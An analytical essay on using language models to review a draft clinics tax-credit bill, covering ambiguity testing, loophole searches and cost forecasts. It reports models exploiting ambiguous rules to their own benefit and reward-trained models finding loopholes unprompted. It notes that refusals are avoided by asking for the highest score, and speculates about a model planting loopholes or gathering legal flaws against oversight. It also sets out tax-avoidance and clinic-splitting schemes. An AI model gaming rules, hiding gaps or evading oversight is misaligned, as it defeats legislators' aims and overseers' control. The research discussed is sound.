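All three models tended to choose the reading that benefited them. Claude did so most often, though far from every time, and GPT-4o least. The tax results are harder to interpret than the game results, because the models often claimed that the government would prefer the lower tax, sometimes on the theory that high rates reduce revenue. In a third task, models were told to keep as many of their objects as possible, and users asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

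A reviewer can use this behaviour by asking one model to argue for the clinic and another for the tax office. If each can base its case on the wording of clause 4, the reviewer has two readings to show the sponsor. Some arguments will be far-fetched, and a person has to discard them. This method also won't find schemes that follow a rule's clear wording but defeat its purpose.

### Whether the disagreement comes from the clause

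Some judges have already consulted models about disputed words. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that this assumes there is one correct answer. A reviewer looking for ambiguity can't assume that.

The more basic objection is that a model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the policy did *not* cover the loss. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same judgement every time.

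That figure makes the models look worse than they were, because one odd answer breaks unanimity and some of the questions would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same judgement at least seven times out of nine in 125 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were small and had little training beyond predicting text. But even two different answers out of nine would matter in a test that treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity.

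Agreement between models can be equally misleading. When asked the simplest question, two small versions of Llama both answered that the policy covered the loss in all 138 disputes, regardless of the wording. Stronger models don't fail this crudely, but they share many wrong answers, as the tests of Colombian law showed.

Running the test on a clear clause helps separate noise from ambiguity. If the models disagree about a careful redraft as often as about clause 4, the problem is probably in the models. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) had models sort rules by whether a fixed check could settle them. GPT-4o changed its answer after a rewording for 44% of borderline rules and 7% of clear ones.

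The office should vary the question but keep the clause's wording unchanged. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model has to understand a text before rephrasing it, and resolves the ambiguity in doing so. A model might paraphrase clause 4 as "patients of any age whom a public agency has referred", and every later reader would then agree on what the clause means.

Defenders of the method reply that newer models are more consistent and that people disagree too. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up study by Petersen and others found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively unaffected by changes in phrasing, but still matched human judgements poorly. Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, and argues that courts match lay opinion no better.

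A test for ambiguity has to show how divided people are, not just what the majority thinks. Purushothama and colleagues checked for this using an earlier survey of more than 1,300 Americans, in which about 30 people judged each dispute. With the best of the nine phrasings, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered the loss. But some of its probabilities were badly wrong. In one case, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked through her floor, and her policy covered sudden flows of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

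Models are therefore good enough to help choose which clauses to show to people, but not to replace those people. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law review article critical of leaving interpretation to models, includes the example of consumer surveys, which US courts already accept in trademark disputes. For clause 4, the best panel would probably include clinic managers and tax officials, because they would have to apply the clause long before a judge saw it.

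### Ambiguity on purpose

Legislators sometimes want a clause to be unclear. Suppose half of the bill's supporters want to help every small clinic, and the other half want to help only with patients from public agencies. Both groups could vote for clause 4 and believe they had won. He et al. note that ambiguous wording can build a majority this way, and that broad wording lets a law adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. But such wording also makes the law harder to apply. US courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to follow, but they rarely have that option with a tax credit.

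Ambiguity may win less support than politicians expect. Dong and colleagues scored statements for ambiguity from four online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The more ambiguous statements didn't attract more support across opposing camps. In a British experiment with AI-written compromise statements, ambiguity reduced the share of people who strongly agreed and barely changed the share who disagreed. But the participants were members of the public reacting to short statements, and legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently. The ambiguity scores also came from simulated readers.

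A checker can't tell from the text whether an ambiguity is a mistake or a deliberate compromise. It can give the sponsor both readings, list the people each would exclude, and draft clearer wording for each. If a log shows that a model wrote the clause and nobody discussed it, the ambiguity is probably not a compromise, and the sponsor has little reason to keep it. If a coalition did depend on the ambiguity, the bill could lose its majority once the wording is clarified, and only the politicians can decide whether to take that risk.

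If the clause isn't changed, a court may eventually have to choose a reading. Lower courts must then follow that decision, and clinics have to plan around it. But the wording will be the same, so a panel that sees only clause 4 would still disagree. A reviewer should therefore look for rulings on the same wording before counting readers' answers. A ruling on adults without referrals wouldn't settle whether a school nurse's advice is a referral. The wait for a ruling can also be long. Congress passed the dialling law in 1991, and the Supreme Court didn't decide what its disputed phrase limited until 30 years later.

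## Searching for loopholes

Suppose the sponsor's office has repaired the Small Clinics Tax Credit Bill. It now cites the right definition of "employee", clinics can meet its deadlines, and clause 4 has only one reading. A health facility with 120 employees gets nothing, as the sponsor intended. The owner then splits it into three companies with 40 employees each. They still treat the same patients in the same building, but each company claims $20,000 a year as a clinic, for a total of $60,000.

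A reviewer who looks for wrong citations, contradictions or ambiguous grammar won't find this problem, because the wording has none of those errors. It falls short only of the sponsor's aim of helping small clinics, which the bill never states. To find the loophole, the reviewer has to know that aim and then look for ways an owner could get the money without serving it.

### Splitting a clinic

The bill doesn't define "facility", so an official could object that three companies behind one reception desk are still one facility. An owner with three licences and three payrolls would have a decent answer. To settle the matter, a drafter could count affiliated companies together:

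> **Clause 1A.** Companies count as one clinic if the same person owns more than half of each.

This defeats the original plan, because the three companies have 120 employees between them. But the owner can keep all of one company and exactly half of the other two, and give the remaining halves to her husband. She then owns more than half of only one company, and he owns more than half of none, so the family still collects $60,000.

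The drafter could change the limit to "half or more" and count spouses as one person. The owner could then sell each company to one of its doctors and charge the doctors enough for rent, equipment and management to absorb the credit. A rule that also covered control by contract would block this, but it might deny independent clinics the credit because they share a landlord or a billing service.

Doctors have used a similar gap. In 1979 the US Tax Court let a surgeon's company set up a pension plan for him alone, without covering the staff of a partnership it half owned. The rules for counting businesses together required a larger ownership share. Congress extended the rules the next year.

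Clinics have a reason to split because of the 50-employee limit and the flat payment per clinic. A credit for each referred patient, at facilities of any size, would remove that reason, but the bill would no longer be specifically for small clinics.

### A model rewarded for good outcomes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find such schemes if training rewarded it only for doing well under a set of rules. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, they took real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, whose loopholes had later been closed. They restored the earlier wording and kept the amendments as the answer key.

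The model, a fairly small open one called Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules, its role and a scoring table. As an airline passenger, for example, it earned one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. It wrote six plans in ordinary language in each of ten rounds. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a hidden list, worked out the consequences and calculated a score.

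The reward for a plan was

$$R = \begin{cases} \eta + q & \text{if } \eta > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \eta = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is 0 if the plan broke a current patch or made no sense, 0.5 if it was valid, and 1 if it also beat the best score so far. The plan's rank within its round gives $q$, a number between 0 and 1. Training then made plans with above-average rewards more likely. After each round, the system wrote a patch against every successful scheme and added it to the rules.

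Liu, Mou and colleagues compared this with three searches that used the same 60 plans per rule system but didn't train the model.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the model repeatedly, without patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Prompting it again after each patch | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combining and varying its best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Training it by reward | 61.25% | 90.85% |

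Recall is the share of historical amendments for which at least one plan exploited the loophole the amendment closed. With ten amendments, as in the airline case, training would rediscover about six loopholes and repeated sampling about five. Precision is the share of plans that match an amendment, so a plan that exploits a new loophole lowers it. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's plans matched no amendment. They call these plans novel true positives, which is generous because only another model rated whether they were feasible.

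Gemini also decided which plans matched which amendments. To check its decisions, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments, and a third settled the 17 on which they disagreed. Gemini agreed with the final labels on 93 pairs (kappa = 0.86). In three of its seven mistakes, Gemini matched an amendment with a plan that did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

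The training could also have taught the model to write plans that score well in the simulator instead of plans that exploit loopholes in the rules. When the researchers asked the model which of two plans would score higher, it was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. This is only mildly reassuring, because training can teach a model to produce high-scoring plans without enabling it to identify them when asked.

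### Whether the model already knew the answers

Many of these loopholes are well known. The model's airline plan recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a longer journey because it costs less and gets off at the layover. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. Travellers have shared this advice online for years. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

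For drug patents, the patches meant to block the model's plans followed the order of real reforms in 2003 and 2013, then continued to proposals that Congress hasn't passed. Liu, Mou and colleagues present this as a sign that the search retraces regulatory history, but a model trained on accounts of that history might well do the same.

The other 40 rule systems offer a better test because the researchers invented them. GPT-5.1 wrote 20 with planted loopholes, which people then refined. It also rewrote each one for a fictional world, such as a magical academy. On the first 20, training reached 52.0% recall and the best untrained search reached 52.4%. On the fictional versions, training reached 52.1% and simple repeated sampling reached 60.6%.

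Training therefore gave no advantage where the model had no real cases to remember. Perhaps it mainly helped the model recall known schemes. The results also fit an explanation from Liu, Mou and colleagues, that each invented system has one concentrated weakness and little is left to find once a plan exploits it.

Memory can't explain everything, though, since repeated sampling found 44% to 61% of the weaknesses planted in rules new to the model. The weaknesses did follow familiar patterns, such as manipulating eligibility (for example, start-ups registering shell companies to multiply a tax incentive). The model had probably learned the general tricks and applied them to new rules, which is also what a reviewer of the clinics bill needs.

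### Why patches led to new loopholes

The researchers continued the training for 100 rounds on five of the real rule systems. They found 65 loopholes in the airline rules and 64 in the drug patent rules, but only 12 in the rules on basketball salaries. Many patches banned a visible feature of a plan but left the reason for it in place, much as clause 1A specifies a share of ownership but still gives owners a reason to split. Later plans often used the same mechanism but described it in more compliant language.

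Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 didn't help much either. It delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed recall, presumably because a plan that obeys the wording avoids most penalties.

Liu, Mou and colleagues conclude that the cycle of searching and patching never stabilizes, though their figures are a little more encouraging. In all five systems, the best score came by round 50, so later loopholes earned less. In four of them, no plan in the last round got past the patches. But each round had only six plans, and patches that banned nearly everything would also have stopped them all.

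### Tax strategies, old and apparently new

Tax law is a harder test because the schemes need many exact steps. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Reconstructing each one took an expert at least nine hours.

In one experiment, researchers gave models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked them for a complete strategy. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Far stronger models have since replaced both.

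One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side gains what the other loses. With invented figures, it works like this:

1. A taxpayer owns 90% of a common trust fund, which holds a straddle. One side is down $1 million and the other is up $1 million.
2. The fund sells the losing side, and $900,000 of the loss passes to the taxpayer.
3. Other investors add money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%.
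4. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and only $100,000 of the gain passes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer can report a net loss of $800,000 even though the straddle lost no money. Congress had restricted deductions from straddles, but the restriction doesn't apply here because the taxpayer sells both sides in one tax year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier version of the strategy. They acknowledge that the training data could have included private tax advice, but think this unlikely. No court has ruled on the strategy, so the conclusion that it works rests on the expert's analysis.

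Memorisation seems a smaller problem here than in SocioHack, because the public sources leave out details needed to use a scheme. When the researchers blanked out one step of a known strategy, the best model restored it exactly only slightly more than half the time.

The models were much worse at rejecting bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it would certainly fail, then asked the models whether it was at least potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. These models have stronger successors too, but an office that asked one of these three for loopholes would have needed a tax lawyer to discard the ones that don't work.

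### Simulated tax planning

A simulation can avoid invented law by limiting a program to moves that someone has translated into code. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype for a multinational company that owns a patent. The program could create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. The researchers wrote the company and tax rules by hand and fixed the revenue in each country, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland.

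The program generated many company structures and ranked those that did business in all four main countries by profit after tax. Profits fell in sharp steps down the ranking, although they should have been roughly equal because the underlying business was the same. The most profitable group used one Dutch tax rule an average of 2.9 times per plan, and the next group used it 0.2 times.

A second program then looked for the pattern behind the profitable plans. In the pattern it found, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it onward. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

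The rediscovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew the scheme when they chose which laws and moves to include. A simulation of the clinics bill could split a company only if someone had included that move. Extending the simulation would also take a lot of manual work, because the language models the researchers tested often mistranslated even simple rules.

A reviewer can make the comparison behind the ranking even without software, by changing the owners, contracts or dates while keeping the patients and staff the same, and checking whether the credit changes. For the facility with 120 employees, the credit rises from nothing to $60,000.

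### Reading a draft as an opponent

Security specialists call a search for weaknesses red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies it to the EU AI Act. The paper cites security expert Bruce Schneier's analogy between vulnerabilities in computer code and loopholes in legal codes, and other work that describes the Act's computing power thresholds as easy to game. The limit of 50 employees is also easy to game.

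SocioHack's list of loophole types can serve as a set of prompts for a human or machine opponent.

| Type | How someone could use it against the clinics bill |
|---|---|
| Manipulating eligibility | Register one facility as three companies |
| Staying just below a threshold | Stop hiring at 49 employees |
| Taking the gain before the cost | Open in December, claim the year's credit and close in January |
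| Exploiting what officials can't see | Move 71 of 120 workers to a staffing agency and report the other 49 |
| Colluding | Have three doctors front for one owner |

The opponent should describe each scheme in full, and a different person should judge it. When Liu, Mou and colleagues asked the trained model whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

### What an empty search shows

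Anyone can check a proposed loophole by following the argument. Here, each company runs a health facility, each has 40 employees, and clause 2 gives $20,000 to every facility with fewer than 50. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that one of those steps is wrong. If nobody can, the reviewer has shown that the wording allows the scheme, but not how many owners would use it or how much it would cost.

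A court may still refuse the payment. In 1935 the US Supreme Court rejected a company reorganisation that followed the tax statute's wording but had no business purpose. The clinic's owner could argue that separate companies limit the losses if one is sued, and a judge might accept that. A sponsor who relies on the courts to close the loophole is taking a risk.

A search that finds nothing provides no comparable argument, only evidence that this searcher found no loopholes with the instructions and time it had. How much that should reassure a reviewer depends on how often the searcher finds loopholes when they exist.

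Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether AI models could find flaws that lawyers had planted in real statutes. In one case, a lawyer slightly narrowed some technical definitions. The new wording looked normal but legalized conduct that the law was supposed to ban. Six models received the original and altered texts, with instructions to review them for Australia's drafting office. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. Stronger models have since replaced all six. The test also accepted only one answer per statute, so a model got no credit for finding a different flaw.

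Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill contains a serious loophole, and a search would find it with probability $r$. After an empty search, the chance is

$$P(\text{loophole} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-r)}{0.5\,(1-r)+0.5} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

At 10% recall, it falls only to 47%, and at SocioHack's 61%, it falls to 28%. The 28% is probably too low, because SocioHack measured recall only on loopholes that people had already found and closed.

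### Drafters who want the gap

Some drafters stand to gain from a loophole, but these estimates assume that loopholes are accidental. People outside the legislature have long written bills. The US House passed a bill to roll back part of the 2010 financial reforms, and 70 of its 85 lines reflected recommendations from the bank Citigroup (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

The practice is common in the states, where companies, industry groups and think tanks circulate ready-made bills. In an investigation with two newspapers, the Center for Public Integrity reported that at least 10,000 bills in eight years copied almost all of their text from such templates, and that more than 2,100 of them became law. The center says reporters identified the copied bills by measuring the longest passage each bill shared with a template and counting shorter shared strings. They estimated that another 10,000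 bills had copied less.

None of this shows that the bills contained hidden loopholes, and many templates openly do what their authors want. But a drafter with a stake in the bill can choose a gap that reviewers are likely to miss. A lobbyist for a hospital chain might offer to define "facility" as "a separately incorporated provider of health care". This looks like a helpful clarification, since the bill lacks a definition, but it makes the splitting scheme much safer.

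Knowing who proposed a clause helps a reviewer decide where to search. The reviewer can ask who would gain from each definition, exception and threshold, and have someone without a stake redraft the important ones from the sponsor's instructions. Language models make authorship harder to trace because a lobbyist can use one to reword a template until few long strings of the original text remain.

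### If the interested drafter is a model

There seems to be no documented case of a language model planting a loophole in a bill on its own initiative. SocioHack shows that training for good outcomes can teach a model to find loopholes without being asked, but finding loopholes is different from hiding them in a draft. Choi and colleagues found that models also exploit ambiguous rules when their instructions give them a goal. A model given both a goal and a drafting task could do what the hospital lobbyist does.

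The reviewer would then lose the most useful clue, because a lobbyist has a client whose business suggests which clauses to distrust. A model's bias could come from its training, hidden instructions from the company that runs it, or documents somebody gave it. A log of the staffer's prompts might show none of these. The same bias could also affect bills in many legislatures at once, whereas the hospital lobbyist has to persuade each one separately.

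Having a second model review the draft would be a weak safeguard, because models share many mistakes and because the drafting model could test its wording against a popular reviewing tool and keep a gap that the tool misses. For clauses that decide who gets money or who escapes a duty, a person should write down what the sponsor wants before seeing any draft, and a second person should look for ways to use the draft to defeat that aim.

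Sadler and Sherburn worry most about laws that govern AI itself, because an advanced system that resisted oversight could collect legal flaws and use them later, when regulators tried to act. Their results suggest that the models of 2025 were far from able to do this reliably.

### The same search in other hands

Clinic owners can find loopholes with the same tools a legislature uses. Until now, elaborate tax planning has mostly served people who can pay specialists, many of whom charge more than $1,000 an hour. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only 5 of their 36 strategies but gave all 36 to researchers at the US tax authority. Liu, Mou and colleagues also withheld plans that people could use against rules still in force.

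Safety training offers little protection. Models often refused when Liu, Mou and colleagues told them to "hack this system", but almost never when asked for the highest score. An owner could just ask which arrangement of 120 employees would earn the largest credit.

The legislature can search for loopholes first and change the text before anyone loses or gains money. It should close a loophole before publishing a description of it, or at least at the same time. After enactment the owners have the advantage, because they need only one scheme that works and can try again whenever a better model appears. The tax authority can repeat the search just as often, but closing a loophole it finds may take another Act.

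## Estimating effects before and after enactment

The sponsor of the Small Clinics Tax Credit Bill will want to know what it costs and whether it keeps small clinics open. A budget estimate addresses the first question. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares these estimates for the US Congress, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that they give a bill's likely effects on the federal budget, compared with spending and revenue under current law. CBO's director, Swagel, says in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* that the office almost always finishes an estimate before a floor vote.

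Besides the budget, an impact assessment usually covers the problem, the alternatives, what would happen if the government did nothing, and who would gain or lose. The $20,000 credit is a transfer, because clinics gain what taxpayers lose. The benefit, if there is one, is care that patients would otherwise have missed. An assessment is wrong if it counts the credit as a benefit but omits the taxpayers' loss, and a reviewer can catch that error without any forecasting.

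### What a reviewer can check beforehand

Suppose a public register lists 4,000 eligible clinics. If each one receives $20,000, the bill costs $80 million a year.

A reviewer can check the multiplication in seconds, and can check the data in a day or so by recounting the clinics on the register using the bill's definition of "employee".

The estimate should also state its assumptions, in this case that every eligible clinic claims the full credit and that no larger facility reorganises to qualify. The reviewer can confirm that the calculation uses these assumptions and that any study cited for them exists, since even official documents may cite studies that don't. No document can confirm that owners will behave as assumed, because that is a forecast.

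Finally, a second person should be able to run the calculation and get the same result. CBO shares code and data in 24 public repositories and offers online tools that let users change some assumptions, according to Swagel. Outsiders can't rerun everything because some of the data are confidential. CBO itself has lost access to income data on students who receive federal aid, after the Education Department began getting some of the data from the tax authority. If a language model wrote the estimate, the reviewer should ask for a spreadsheet or code, because the same prompt may produce a different figure the next time. Getting the same result rules out some mistakes but doesn't show that the assumptions are sound.

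### Microsimulation

The $80 million treats all clinics alike. A microsimulation applies the rule separately to each household or firm in a sample, then scales up the results. If record $i$ represents $w_i$ real clinics and the rule gives it $c_i$ dollars, the total cost is

$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Suppose a sample contains 200 clinics, each representing 20 real ones, and the credit can reduce a clinic's tax to zero but no further.

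| Tax owed per clinic | Clinics in sample | Real clinics represented | Credit per clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 or more | 100 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $40 million |
| $8,000 | 50 | 1,000 | $8,000 | $8 million |
| Nothing | 50 | 1,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

The bill now costs $48 million a year. Clause 2 leaves open whether the credit is refundable. If it is, the annual cost returns to $80 million, an increase of $32 million.

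A language model can replace a larger survey sample for some predictions than for others. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) gave open models descriptions of people from an American household survey. The models' knowledge was equivalent to about 20 survey responses for predicting hourly wages, but about 600 for predicting home ownership.

A basic microsimulation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. The sample records a facility with 120 employees as one facility, so the simulation gives it nothing. But if 500 larger facilities each split into three companies small enough to qualify, they collect

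$$500 \times 3 \times \$20{,}000 = \$30 \text{ million}$$

and the bill costs $110 million. The arithmetic is certain, but the 500 is a guess. With 250 splits the bill costs $95 million, and with 1,000 it costs $140 million.

A modeller could replace the guess with a rule, such as "owners split whenever it pays". If running two extra companies costs $35,000 a year, an owner gains $25,000 by splitting, and the simulation would split every facility that can qualify this way. But some owners won't learn of the scheme, and others will think it isn't worth the trouble. The modeller then needs the share of owners who would split, and the best source is an earlier credit with a similar gap, if there was one. Other responses need their own assumptions. For example, a clinic with 49 employees may stop hiring, and a landlord who knows about the credit may raise the rent.

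Knowing the credit's cost doesn't show whether it works. Suppose 4% of the 4,000 clinics normally close each year and the credit reduces this to 3%. It then saves 40 clinics a year, at $2 million each. But officials will see only the 120 that close. They have to estimate how many would have closed without the credit, which economists call the counterfactual. This remains difficult even after enactment.

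### How well people have predicted costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known comparison of predicted and actual costs. It covered 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only 3. The 1999 working paper of the same title, which covered 25 rules, counted a prediction as accurate if the later figure fell within the predicted range or, where the prediction was a single estimate, within 25% of it.

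The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that regulation costs less than governments expect. The two main US agencies in the sample overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. Estimates of total cost were often too high because the rules cut less pollution than predicted, so the public also benefited less than expected.

Sometimes people found a cheaper way to comply. Officials setting a limit on a chemical in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers adapted and had to destroy only three. Estimates may also be too high because industry protests when a figure is too low, while few people have a comparable reason to object to a high one.

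Newer work also finds that it is hard to predict how firms will respond to a rule. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected.

Across 34 comparisons of predicted and later outcomes, Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* counts 22 benefit estimates in the same project: 10 were at least 25% too high, 6 were about right and 6 were too low. Some estimates were much further off. In 2013 and 2014, the market prices of credits that fuel companies needed under a biofuel rule rose as much as 1,400% above the EPA's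 cost estimates. Those prices are an upper limit on the rule's cost and probably included some speculation, but even typical prices were well above the estimates.

None of these samples is random, because researchers study rules that have usable data. Economic incentives such as tradable permits are rare in regulation as a whole, but 8 of the 25 rules in the 1999 sample used them, and regulators had overestimated the costs of 7 of those 8.

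CBO reviews its forecasts every year. In its review of fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection was 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending. Its long-run average errors are about 6% for revenue and 3% for spending. Part of the 2025 error came from new tariffs, which CBO doesn't try to predict.

These figures offer little guidance on a single bill. Errors in different taxes partly cancel out in the total, and the average error for corporate income tax alone is 18%. CBO also adds its cost estimates for newly passed laws to the projection before comparing it with the outcome, which mixes any error about one law with all the others. In 2025 CBO underestimated corporate tax by $42 billion. The clinics credit is about 0.2% of that, so even a large error in the bill's estimate could go unnoticed in the review.

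### Language models as forecasters

A model tested on past policies, like one tested on old loopholes, may reproduce the results from its training data instead of predicting them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites research in which models often reproduced old economic figures almost exactly, even when told to ignore information from after a historical cut-off date.

A safer test uses results that became public only after the model's training ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used the registered plans of economic studies to test how well six models could predict the effects the studies would find. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, answered 862 questions about 21 papers released from May 2026, after its reported knowledge cut-off of 30 April. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared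 with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. Their 80% ranges contained the reported result 75% to 83% of the time, except for the oldest model, GPT-5.1, whose ranges contained it 65% of the time.

To keep the models from relying on memory, Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press. The models recognised results from some of the excluded papers. The forecasts still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best. The models may still have remembered some findings, but that probably doesn't explain the result.

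Applying the result to the clinics bill is harder. Nearly all of the studies were randomised trials with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Participants in a trial also rarely have the chance to reorganise a company to get into it. Even if the typical error carried over, it would be too large here. With 4% of clinics closing each year, one standard deviation is about 0.196, so the error would be

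$$0.053 \times 0.196 \approx 0.0104$$

or about 42 clinics out of 4,000. The credit's whole supposed effect is 40.

*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on legislation and other policy measures. The models predict whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of people and organisations it affects, and whether it helps or harms them. The test cases date from 2024 or later, after the main model's training cut-off. A small open model trained on the historical record best predicted who gains and who loses, and having separate models play the affected parties did no better. Much stronger models than this one now exist. But the score covers only the direction of an effect, so a model could get full marks for predicting that small clinics gain without estimating how many facilities would split.

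A more specialised approach gives the model conventional estimates to work from. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts which of China's flexible workers will join a pension scheme. Its predictions improved mainly because they added pension rules and statistical estimates to the prompt and filtered errors out of the training examples. A reviewer would therefore have to check the statistical estimates too.

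An office that wants to use such forecasts can build its own record of their accuracy. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects predictions of economic indicators before the official figures come out, so the models cannot have memorised the answers. Budget staff could store a model's forecast and their own on the day a bill passes, then compare both with the outcome.

### Pilots, phased starts and expiry clauses

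If nobody can predict an effect, the legislature can try the law on a small scale first. For example, it could pay the credit to clinics chosen by lottery and compare them with the rest.

However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly closures from 4% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the pilot would need about 5,300 clinics in each group, and only 4,000 exist in total. If the pilot ran for four years, about 15% of clinics would close in one group and 11.5% in the other, and 1,400 clinics in each would be enough. A legislature that wants an answer within a year should measure something that changes faster, such as opening hours.

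The sponsor would also learn little about splitting from a pilot. Few owners will set up three companies for a credit that may disappear, and a lottery can exclude newly registered companies. A phased start is better. If the law makes the credit permanent in every state but starts it in 25 chosen by lot, owners there have a reason to reorganise, and officials can compare new registrations with those in the other 25. Owners in the other states may reorganise early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

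The law can also limit the damage from a bad forecast. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that regulatory schemes often have escape hatches in case compliance costs much more than expected. A spending cap would serve this purpose for the clinics credit. With a $90 million cap and $110 million in claims, each claim would pay about $16,400. The cap would protect the budget, but honest clinics would receive less because other owners had split their clinics.

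An expiry clause ends the credit on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which forces a decision, though not necessarily an informed one. The US income tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010. Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent, after millions of people had come to rely on them. An expiry date can also make a bill look cheaper than it is likely to be. A ten-year estimate of the clinics credit would show a cost of $800 million if the credit were permanent and $400 million if it ended after five years, even if everyone expected a renewal.

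### Whether promised reviews happen

Fraas and colleagues note that every US administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to review their rules, and that one statute requires agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small organisations within ten years. But these reviews rarely calculate a rule's actual costs and benefits. The EPA produced one backward-looking study and a couple of forecasts under a provision of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments.

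Few finished studies exist, which suggests a low completion rate, though a reliable figure is hard to find. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts but found only 25 rules with both a prediction and a detailed later estimate. Several experts named rules with well-known cost errors, but no detailed evidence turned up for those rules. The US government's annual reports are little help. The report for fiscal year 2023, published by the White House in 2025, summarises agencies' estimates for 82 rules, but these are generally predictions.

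Agencies have some reason to avoid reviewing the effects of existing rules, since the work takes staff away from new rules and may prove embarrassing. Budget offices may also need prompting to review their estimates. The National Taxpayers Union's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates* describes a proposal that would make CBO compare the actual effects of major laws with its original estimates.

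A good review also needs a comparison planned in advance. Morgenstern describes a study of a federal rule meant to keep one type of salmonella out of eggs. The researcher compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs, before and after the rule took effect. The researcher found no detectable difference, which doesn't prove the rule failed. Counting only the egg-related cases would have confused the rule's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

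Fraas and colleagues recommend choosing the outcomes, methods and data for a review when the agency adopts the rule. Clause 3 of the specimen bill already requires a yearly report but doesn't specify what goes in it. The sponsor could add:

> **Clause 3A.** The report must state the clinic's owners, its number of employees and the number of patients it treated.
>
> **Clause 6.** Within five years, the national audit office must publish the cost of the credit and its effect on clinic closures, and compare both with the estimates made before this Act passed.

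A clinic that closes may never send its last report, so the auditors would need the licensing register as well. They would also need records from before the first payment for facilities with 50 or more employees, because those facilities have no duty to report until they split.
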